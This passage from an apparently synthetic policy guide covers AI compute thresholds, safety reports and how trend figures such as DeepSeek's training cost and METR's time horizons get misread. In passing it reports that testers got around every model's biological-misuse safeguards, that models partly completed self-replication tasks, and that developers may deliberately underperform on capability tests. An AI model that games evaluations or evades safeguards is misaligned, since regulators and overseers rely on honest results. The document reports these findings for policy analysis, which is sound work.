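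Distillation is another way to get a capable model below the threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. New York's legislature first addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped them. A defender of the final law could argue that it still covers the larger model, so that model's developer has already had to consider the main risks. That helps less if another company distills the model and removes the safeguards.

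Newsom made a broader objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute doesn't track every risk, and proposes using a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

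Using the threshold as an initial filter works well for large, harmless models. Under the AI Act, a developer can present evidence that its model isn't among the most advanced, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. The filter works less well for small, dangerous models, because those below the threshold don't automatically get a further review. The EU has a partial remedy: an official scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

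California and New York have added revenue tests to their compute thresholds. In California, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million in response to opponents. New York's original law instead set the threshold for a "large developer" at more than $100 million in total spending on compute, but the amended version uses California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

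A revenue threshold is simple to check and spares small firms the heaviest duties. But revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train one of the world's largest models and face only the lighter duties.

Capability tests would address the actual concern most directly. But they take place after training, benchmarks saturate within a few years, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to get the best score out of its model. It is probably most sensible to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. The EU's system is already fairly close to this. The Commission looks at benchmark results when a developer disputes its model's classification, and the Act lets the Commission add benchmarks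 to the criteria.

### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold every six months, looking at the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic progress. Training compute roughly doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for growth until the next one. They also wanted the regulator to keep in-house experts instead of convening a new committee each time, which would create permanent jobs for people with trends research skills.

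California's legislature kept the power to update the definitions that determine which developers its law covers. SB 1047 would have created a board that could update by regulation which models the law covered. Earlier versions of SB 53 gave the state's Attorney General a similar power over which developers were covered. In September 2025, legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and gave the Department of Technology only an advisory role, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The department must report by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

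The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 1, 2026. Anyone could comment, so trends researchers had an unusually open way to influence a legal definition. The state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August.

Under the law, the department has to take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, and of comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These preferences favour compute over capability tests, which developers can't run before training and outsiders can't easily repeat. The department can still recommend a capability test, but it would have to explain why the benefits outweigh those drawbacks.

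Any change will then need a new bill. If the department recommends one in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the largest training runs would be 4.5 times bigger at the recent growth rate, and the median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would have risen from 24 to 47.

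## Briefing legislators and contributing to international reports

Officials also use trend figures for decisions unrelated to compute thresholds, such as how much electricity to plan for or how soon to strengthen cybersecurity. The figures reach them through private briefings, hearings, consultation responses, commissioned studies and international reports. Researchers have far more control over how people understand a figure in a briefing than in a hearing.

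### Briefings, hearings and commissioned studies

In a private briefing, the researcher can explain the uncertainty and correct misunderstandings on the spot. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI, congressional staff on Capitol Hill, and the British government's AI directorate. Nobody paid for these briefings. Epoch's yearly review names the audiences but doesn't describe what was said or any decisions that followed, so it shows that Epoch had access to policymakers but not that it influenced them.

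A researcher's figures can enter the public record of a hearing without the researcher being there. At an April 2025 hearing on AI data centres and their power supply, Representative Ansari added articles on data centres' water use to the record, from the Washington Post, Business Insider and the University of Tulsa (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The writer of such an article chooses how to present a figure and whether to include its range. Epoch counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, so many legislators probably see its numbers this way.

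Responding to consultations is the easiest route for a researcher without contacts. California's review of its definition of a frontier model, for example, was open to everyone. A useful response answers the question the officials asked and includes the data, so their staff can check the answer.

Governments also pay researchers for advice. The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office both hired Epoch AI for consultations in 2025. Epoch's *Work with our experts* offers clients full reports, technical briefings and monitoring of particular data centres. The client chooses the question, though, which may not be the one the researcher considers most important.

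Researchers' data can also reach officials through someone else's report. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a policy organisation, told Epoch that a report on Germany's AI computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters. He said the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Fox was also a core writer of the International AI Safety Report, the best-known reference report on AI risk. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

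More than 30 people wrote the report, including Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Staff at the AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. The writers summarised research published before December 2025, and cited many of Epoch's web pages as well as peer-reviewed papers.

An asterisk in the reference list marks an industry source, meaning that an AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors belong to such a company. Funding is not a criterion, so Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark has no asterisk even though OpenAI commissioned it.

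Outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. The panel has nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The 29 countries do not include the United States. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

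The panel gives technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. Under the rules summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), contributors should seek consensus, explain where experts disagree and record dissenting views if necessary. A government can therefore object to a sentence but can't remove it. Governments have more power over the UN climate panel's reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

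Trends researchers can contribute as writers or reviewers, or by publishing work that the writers can cite. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. A result published in January 2026 was too late for that edition, which came out in February. There are some chances to contribute between editions, since Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in 2025, the second in November, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). A UN scientific panel has also begun similar work, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to July 1, 2026.

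### What the 2026 edition takes from Epoch and METR

Bengio and colleagues rely heavily on both organisations in their chapter on future capabilities. They use Epoch's data for charts of benchmark scores, training compute and company revenue. The table shows some of the other findings they cite.

| Finding | Source | How Bengio and colleagues present the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year | Epoch AI | They project it forward only "if this trend were to continue" |
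| Algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by 2–6 times a year | Ho and colleagues | Best estimate of 3, but the data can't exclude 2 or 6 |
| AI completes 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, and this length doubles every seven months | METR | 80% is probably too unreliable for many professional uses |
| AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks | METR | One study, cited beside others that found gains |
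| Six years of AI progress could soon happen in two | METR | Median chance of 20% from AI forecasting experts and 8% from superforecasters |

They also describe four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible and say experts disagree on which is most likely. This is honest, but it gives little help to an official who has to write a single budget.

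Forecasters often write "if this trend continues", which can make a projection sound more cautious than it is. Bengio and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time to project that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, two months after they published. The wording implies that the trend might stop, but barely suggests that it might speed up.

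The chapter also gives two figures for how much training compute will grow by 2030, 125-fold in the opening summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. A legislator who reads only the summary will come away with a figure about 25 times smaller. The two passages may count from different dates, since fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase over three years and a 3,125-fold increase over five.

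### One figure from source to recommendation

Figures can change when they are used in policy advice. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimated algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Bengio and colleagues rounded this to threefold, with a range of two to six.

The chapter's opening summary turns the range into a projection that training methods will become two to six times more efficient each year until 2030. Another passage describes the same range as a gain in performance, which is a different quantity from a reduction in the compute needed.

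Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper end of this range, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. They conclude that regulators "will therefore need to consider frameworks that can adapt" to rapid change.

The arithmetic doesn't fit the stated assumption. Sixfold progress a year for four years cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300 (6^4). A cut of 10 to 100 times over four years implies 1.8- to 3.2-fold progress a year, in the lower part of the range. Ho led the original study and was one of the writers, so including a source's author doesn't guarantee that such a mismatch gets noticed.

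The conclusion still holds, because the compute needed would fall about 19-fold in four years even at Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of 2.1-fold a year. But the mismatch would matter if an official used the figure to choose a number. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP after a 100-fold reduction and about 8 × 10^22 FLOP after a 1,300-fold reduction.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

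Bengio's team worked from other people's research, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. Until late 2025, the institute shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview that December. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the overview's purpose as cutting through "hype and misinformation".

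The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model, and for some subjects they compared the results with those of human experts.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with 1–3 years' experience | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
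| Simplified steps towards an AI copying itself across the internet | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time to get around a model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The last row is good news, but the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. In another experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher for those with AI than for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

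Some of the percentages are easy to misread. Models beat biology experts by "up to 60%" on open-ended questions, but this is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the models scored about 61%.

In its published results, the institute doesn't name the models it tested, and it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers can't repeat the tests or tell which company's safeguards improved. It also warns that its results aren't a forecast and may understate what models can do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

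The AI Security Institute planned regular editions, but there appears to be no second one yet. It has published newer results separately, and some of the December figures are now out of date. In the first edition, the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By 2026, according to the institute, it was doubling every few months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. Models in the first edition also struggled with the early stages of a simulated multi-step attack, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish. The newer results are therefore a better basis for briefing a committee on cyber risk.

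### What an outside institute and a government unit can say

The AI Security Institute sometimes gets access to models before release, or to versions with different safeguards from the public ones, and it can run experiments too sensitive for most outsiders. Epoch usually has to wait for a public release or for a company to commission a test, but it can then name the model, publish its reasoning and let anyone recalculate the result. A legislator who doubts one of Epoch's compute estimates can ask another expert to check it, but mostly has to trust the government's testers when their tests are confidential.

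The AI Security Institute and Epoch each have reasons to be careful about what they say. The Institute is part of a government department, so its staff can't easily criticise government policy in public. It also works with companies to test their safeguards, and they might be less willing to cooperate if it said whose were weakest. Epoch doesn't have these constraints, but it sells work to AI companies.

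The government testers also rely on outside research. They used Epoch's compute estimates to study whether larger models are more persuasive, and METR's method to measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In late 2025, they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, close to METR's estimate of seven. The agreement is useful evidence because the tasks were different, but the shared method could have introduced the same error into both results.

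### Writing a one-page brief

A brief is for someone who has to make a decision and may read only one page. It should start with the decision, then give one figure with its range and date in the same sentence, because staff may copy only that sentence. The rest of the page explains what would change the figure and what it doesn't show.

Before writing the brief, the researcher should check whether the range helps to choose between the options. If every option makes sense at one end of the range or the other, the researcher should say in the brief that the figure isn't enough to choose between them.

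Suppose a parliamentary committee is considering a law that would make hospitals and water companies install urgent security updates quickly. It has to decide whether the duty should start in 6 months or in 18. The relevant finding comes from the AI Security Institute, whose website in October 2026 featured a comparison of "open weight" models, which anyone can download, with "closed" ones, which companies run on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A brief on this finding could read:

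> The committee is deciding whether the duty to install urgent security updates should start in 6 months or in 18. AI models that anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best company-run models on hacking tests, according to results on the AI Security Institute's website in October 2026. If that gap holds, free models will match today's best well before an 18-month start date, but may or may not do so before a 6-month one. This matters because a company can monitor its own model and block people who misuse it, but it can't do that once they have downloaded a model. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it would grow if developers stopped releasing their strongest models for free or if company-run models suddenly pulled ahead. It would have to exceed 18 months for free models not to catch up with today's best before the later start date. The estimate is based on two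 recent free models. It doesn't show how many attacks to expect, how well the models would do against a hospital that is actively defending itself, or whether an earlier start is worth the cost to hospitals and water companies.

Although the narrowing gap would make a stronger headline, the brief doesn't lead with it, because the old and new ranges overlap and the committee's choice doesn't depend on which is right. The brief also doesn't give a probability for the range of 4 to 7 months, because it isn't a confidence interval. It leaves out the 4-to-8-month gap in the Frontier AI Trends Report, which is based on general benchmarks and METR's time horizons and would be confusing here.

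### Informing and advocating

The sample brief doesn't recommend a date, but most readers will see that it makes waiting 18 months look riskier. Even the choice of topic can push a reader towards a policy. A brief on what quick updates cost hospitals could be just as accurate and make waiting look better.

Official bodies have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but IISD, a sustainable-development institute, titled its news item on their report *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI Security Institute staff openly but mildly advocate the safety practices that they think developers need most urgently, and say that the institute isn't trying to make them mandatory.

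Some technical staff say openly that they want to influence decisions. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving describes the job of the institute's chief scientist as technical work motivated by policy. Irving wants to inform governments about AI risks and help society coordinate on reducing them, because safety research is progressing too slowly compared with AI.

Analysts have good reason to say which policy they prefer. They often know better than anyone how a figure could mislead, and a legislator who has to interpret it alone may draw a bad conclusion. Analysts have preferences whether or not they reveal them, and readers can allow for a bias they know about. Analysts who say nothing also leave the interpretation to people with more to gain. Tobacco companies, for example, spent years using gaps in the evidence to argue against regulation.

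The first objection is that someone who can estimate training compute within a factor of two may know little about enforcement, constitutional law or what a hospital can afford. Many policy choices also depend on values, including which models a compute threshold should cover.

Taking a position can also damage later work. An analyst who has publicly backed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will find it harder to publish evidence that the threshold was a mistake, and opponents will have a reason to dismiss the analyst's other numbers. Epoch's rule against recommendations avoids much of this problem. US law also limits how much lobbying a charity like Epoch can do, but exempts nonpartisan analysis.

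For most briefs, a conditional statement is the best compromise. "If you want to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, 10^25 FLOP is too low" gives legislators something to act on and leaves the aim to them, since they were elected to choose it. When officials directly ask outside experts for a recommendation, as the European Commission did, refusing to give one isn't much help. Erben and colleagues recommended a new threshold, but they also gave their reasons and described what would prove them wrong, so readers who disagreed with the recommendation could still use the analysis.

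## Preventing and correcting misread figures

An analyst who writes a careful brief can't control how others repeat its figures. Journalists, officials and other analysts often drop the words that explain what a figure measured. The best-known case is DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which was plausible and clearly explained when the company published it but still misled many people about how much AI costs.

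### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million. Pre-training makes up $5.328 million of this, and the rest is for training on longer texts and post-training. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

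When DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure for V3, the programmer Simon Willison correctly read it as the cost of training a model close to the frontier. The misreading spread a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Quartz, for example, reported that $5.6 million was the cost to train and develop the model, but the figure left out DeepSeek's research and experiments, which are part of development.

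People then compared the figure with everything American companies spend on AI. President Trump told House Republicans he hoped the US could get the same result without "spending billions and billions", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). But DeepSeek had probably spent billions too. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, almost 290 times as much as the training run, and that running them cost another $944 million.

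A fair comparison is with other training runs. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to $62 million at the same hourly price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei runs a competitor, but both comparisons suggest that V3 was between a few times and about ten times cheaper to train than similar American models, not hundreds of times cheaper.

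Other people thought that DeepSeek had understated the cost of training V3, so Epoch AI checked it. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips for about 55 days, which implies utilisation of 23%. That is below the usual range, so if anything the run was expensive for a model of this design. Epoch AI guessed that R1's extra training cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Adding that to V3's cost gives a best figure of about $5.9 million for the final training of both models.

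DeepSeek's low costs came up in arguments for very different policies. Trump wanted companies to spend less. Patrick's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China* reports that Congress was told at a House hearing to spend more on research. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* reports that American technology companies used the alarm about DeepSeek to lobby for looser limits on chip exports. Amodei, who had corrected the comparison, argued for strict limits. The right figure wouldn't have settled any of these disputes, but it would have shown that a few million dollars isn't enough to compete at the frontier.

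### Corrections that added new errors

Amodei published his correction two days after Trump's speech, and other specialists soon made the same point. But some of the corrections contained mistakes too. *DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the figure isn't comparable with American companies' development costs, but wrongly adds that it leaves out post-training, which accounts for only about $10,000 of the total.

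CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, made a larger mistake by describing the $6 million as the cost of R1's final training run, excluding the "much larger foundational training" that came before. The figure is for V3, and almost all of it is foundational training. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions* overstated the cost by treating SemiAnalysis's estimate of the company's spending as the cost of training one model.

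The $294,000 figure for R1 then caused the same confusion. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented it as refuting Amodei's forecast that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion, although the article also mentions the $6 million spent on the base model. The cost of a short run that improves an existing model can't test a forecast about the most expensive future models.

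AI tools can make these mistakes too. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI research tools, describes an automated fact-checker that examined a claim that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The checker correctly flagged this number as a thousand times too high. But it also wrongly labeled the $5.6 million an outside estimate absent from DeepSeek's paper, and the human reviewer approved its verdict. The wrong unit is easy to spot with arithmetic, because 2.788 billion chip-hours on 2,048 chips would take 155 years.

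### METR's time horizon

METR measures its time horizon in hours, so people easily mistake it for the time an AI model can work alone. *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book, makes this mistake when it presents the horizon as a measure of "how long AI can work autonomously" and describes a model that works independently for five hours. The five hours are actually the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model may need only an hour or two.

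The 50% success rate can also mislead, because it suggests that a failed task is worth trying again. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range close to GPT-5's time horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its shorter tasks. In a January 2026 note on misinterpretations, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026). On the simple curve described earlier, with k = 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about six minutes. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how much the length of task a company can hand over depends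 on the required success rate. As an everyday check, Epoch AI points out that people still spend a lot of time writing emails, though most take less than an hour to write.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Marcus writes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's researchers never claimed their result covered tasks in general, but that people on social media did. METR's paper first appeared as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and is now called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Adding "Software" was an easy and sensible fix, though the chart was already famous by then.

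People usually quote the horizon without its uncertainty range, which is very wide. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the task lengths at which the best models improved during 2025. A model with an even chance of passing each of 14 tasks would pass between five and nine of them only about four times in five.

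The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. A brief for officials should therefore usually lead with the growth rate.

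METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's faster trend would have reached a working week at about the same time. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

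Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to use METR's measurements to predict how much of a company's research AI can do, though it doesn't mean the measurements are wrong, because the tasks were different.

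Published accounts have partly adopted the correction. The International AI Safety Report gave officials the success rate along with the task length. Faisal and Newsroom America both explain that the hours are human working time. However, Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate, and both articles give the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, while the original paper's main estimate was seven months.

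### The 16-month doubling

In 2020 a team at OpenAI estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture, had been doubling every 16 months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written after California passed SB 53 in 2025, presents this figure as a general historical trend and uses it to argue that the state will have to update its 10^26 FLOP threshold repeatedly.

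A 16-month doubling is growth of 1.68 times a year. Amodei, whose team published the original paper, wrote in January 2025 that the pace had probably increased a lot since then, and guessed it was about four times a year. Both estimates for language models discussed earlier are also faster than a 16-month doubling, with doubling times of about 8 and 11 months. The correction was available before the commentary came out, but the writer doesn't seem to have seen it.

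The newer figures strengthen Reason Foundation's argument, since faster progress makes a fixed threshold go out of date sooner. The old figure would do more harm if an official used it to decide how often to review the law. Over three years, a 16-month doubling time cuts the compute needed for a given ability about 5-fold, while an 8-month doubling time cuts it about 23-fold.

### Kinds of error

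Many misread figures contain more than one error. The 16-month rule is old and comes from a narrow sample, and people often misinterpret the five-hour horizon and quote it without a range. It helps to look for each error separately, because different checks catch different errors.

| Error | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Old number | The 16-month doubling | Find the last year of data, not the year of publication |
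| Wrong unit or quantity | 2,788M chip-hours; one run's cost taken as a company's spending | Work out what else would have to be true |
| Narrow sample stretched | Software tasks taken as all work | Put the sample in the same sentence as the figure |
| Estimate stated as measurement | $5.576 million for V3 | Change each assumed input and recalculate |
| Missing range | "About five hours" for Claude Opus 4.5 | Ask whether both ends of the range support the same conclusion |

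DeepSeek's figure depends on an assumed rental price, though its four digits make it look like a measurement. Only the chip-hours came from the company's records. V3 would have cost $4.2 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and $8.4 million at $3. "About $6 million at rental prices" would have been more honest.

### Writing a caption and testing it

In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart to show that AI is a "supersonic tsunami". It had dates along the bottom and rising blue bars, but no vertical axis. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, Novak (2026) couldn't tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or benchmark scores. Musk's chatbot, Grok, couldn't explain it either.

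Most misleading charts do have axes, so analysts need a stricter standard than that. A caption should give the quantity and its unit, the sample, the date, the range and anything important that the figure leaves out. It should also make clear whether the number is an estimate. A caption for METR's result could read:

> This figure measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works faster. The December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It is based on about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research.

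People often crop captions when they share a chart, so the point readers are most likely to misread belongs on the chart itself. METR could label the axis "time the task takes a person" instead of "time horizon". Changing the unit can also help. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a language model, gives training time instead of a single dollar figure like DeepSeek's. This avoids confusion about cost, but readers also need the number of chips, because a day on 1,024 chips is 16 times as much computing as a day on 64.

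Charts with a logarithmic axis need an extra warning. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the axis. Fithian recommends showing the horizons alongside diagnostic plots that reveal such problems.

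The analyst should then test the chart on people outside the field, cropped as they would see it on social media. The analyst should ask them a question that someone who has misread the chart will answer wrongly, because a person who has misread it will probably still say it is clear. For METR's chart, the analyst could ask how long the model takes to do a five-hour task. For DeepSeek's figure, the analyst could ask whether a new company with $6 million could have built V3 from scratch.

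One tester isn't enough. If a third of readers would misunderstand the chart, one tester has a 33% chance of revealing the problem, while five have an 87% chance. Asking a chatbot to summarise the chart in one sentence also helps, since many readers will do the same. If the summary drops the range or the success rate, the caption probably needs to be shorter.

### Issuing a correction

Analysts should correct all their errors, including small ones, but they don't have to publicise every correction equally. METR found in early 2026 that a mistake in its curve-fitting had inflated the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of weak models, which made growth look slightly faster than it was. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%, which is small compared with their ranges.

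METR recorded the change in its public update log on March 3, eleven days after it had added Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, METR (2026) published an explanation with the old and new results for every model. It also tested other reasonable choices, some of which affected the results more than the original mistake. For example, leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. The correction was excellent except that the log entry omits the size of the change, so someone who had quoted an earlier figure couldn't tell from the log whether it still held.

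Amodei's correction of another DeepSeek figure was less prominent than it should have been. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100 chips, but the reports were of 50,000 chips from NVIDIA's Hopper family, which also includes the H800 and the H20. In a footnote, he quoted his earlier statement, explained the mistake and wrote that it didn't change the situation much. But the mistake mattered for his argument about export controls, because the US had never allowed H100 sales to China, whereas H800 sales were legal until October 2023 and H20 sales still were. His original claim implied that DeepSeek had obtained 50,000 smuggled chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 10,000 H100s.

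When other people misread a correct figure, the publisher can't reply to all of them. It should respond when an official or legislator has relied on the misreading, or when a major news outlet has repeated it. For an error of either kind, a workable procedure is:

1. Check the original source again, including its tables and footnotes. CSIS and CyberScoop could have avoided their mistakes this way.
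2. Correct the page where the figure first appeared. Give the date, the old value and the new one, and keep the address the same so that existing links lead to the correction.
3. State which conclusions change and which don't.
4. Write directly to anyone known to have used the figure in a decision, starting with those whose decision is still open.
5. Offer a replacement sentence that is short enough to copy.
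6. Search for the figure again a month later, to see which version people are using.

The replacement sentence for DeepSeek could be "The final training of V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting research, experiments or staff." It is only slightly longer than the misleading version, so a journalist has little reason to cut it.

A correction is most urgent when someone is about to act on the figure. If a committee votes on Thursday, a phone call to its staff on Wednesday helps more than a detailed article the following week. The analyst should call even if the new number isn't ready, because staff can at least remove the old one from their papers.

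### How far the publisher is to blame

Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for training V3 "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism is mostly unfair, because DeepSeek listed the exclusions directly after the figure, in a technical report for specialists who knew what a training run was. But DeepSeek also made the figure sound more complete than it is by calling it V3's "total training costs" and writing that V3 needed "only" 2.788 million chip-hours for its "full training".

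DeepSeek had less excuse by the time it published the $294,000 figure for R1. It had seen journalists, investors and a president misunderstand its first figure, so it could have expected people to misunderstand this one too. The obvious precaution was to give the combined cost of V3 and R1 wherever the smaller figure appeared.

METR's case is harder because measuring in hours of human work made its chart useful but easy to misread. A more technical unit would have caused less misunderstanding, but far fewer people would have heard of the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* credits METR with being open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but accuses it of being less open about its small and biased sample of human testers. Marcus puts more of the blame on those who posted about the chart. METR did publish the limitations, but it took nine months to publish its note on common misinterpretations,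 and by then many people had learned the wrong meaning.

A publisher can't prevent deliberate misuse, and would publish very little if it tried. But it is responsible for misreadings it could have predicted and easily prevented, for example with a clearer axis label. Its responsibility grows once it knows about a misreading, because the mistaken version often attracts more attention than the correct one, and the publisher benefits from that attention.

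## Advising governments on growth and jobs as an economist

Ministers often want to know whether AI will raise growth or eliminate jobs, and they usually ask economists. Finance ministries, central banks and statistical offices already employ many of them, so this is an older and better established route into AI policy than compute analysis. But the answers are very uncertain. In some published estimates, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, while in others it leads to faster growth than any country has ever had. Most of the gap comes from differing assumptions.

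### The task-based model

Economists who study automation usually divide the economy's work into tasks, such as checking an invoice or driving a lorry. Employers give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less, so they automate a task with AI when AI becomes the cheaper choice.

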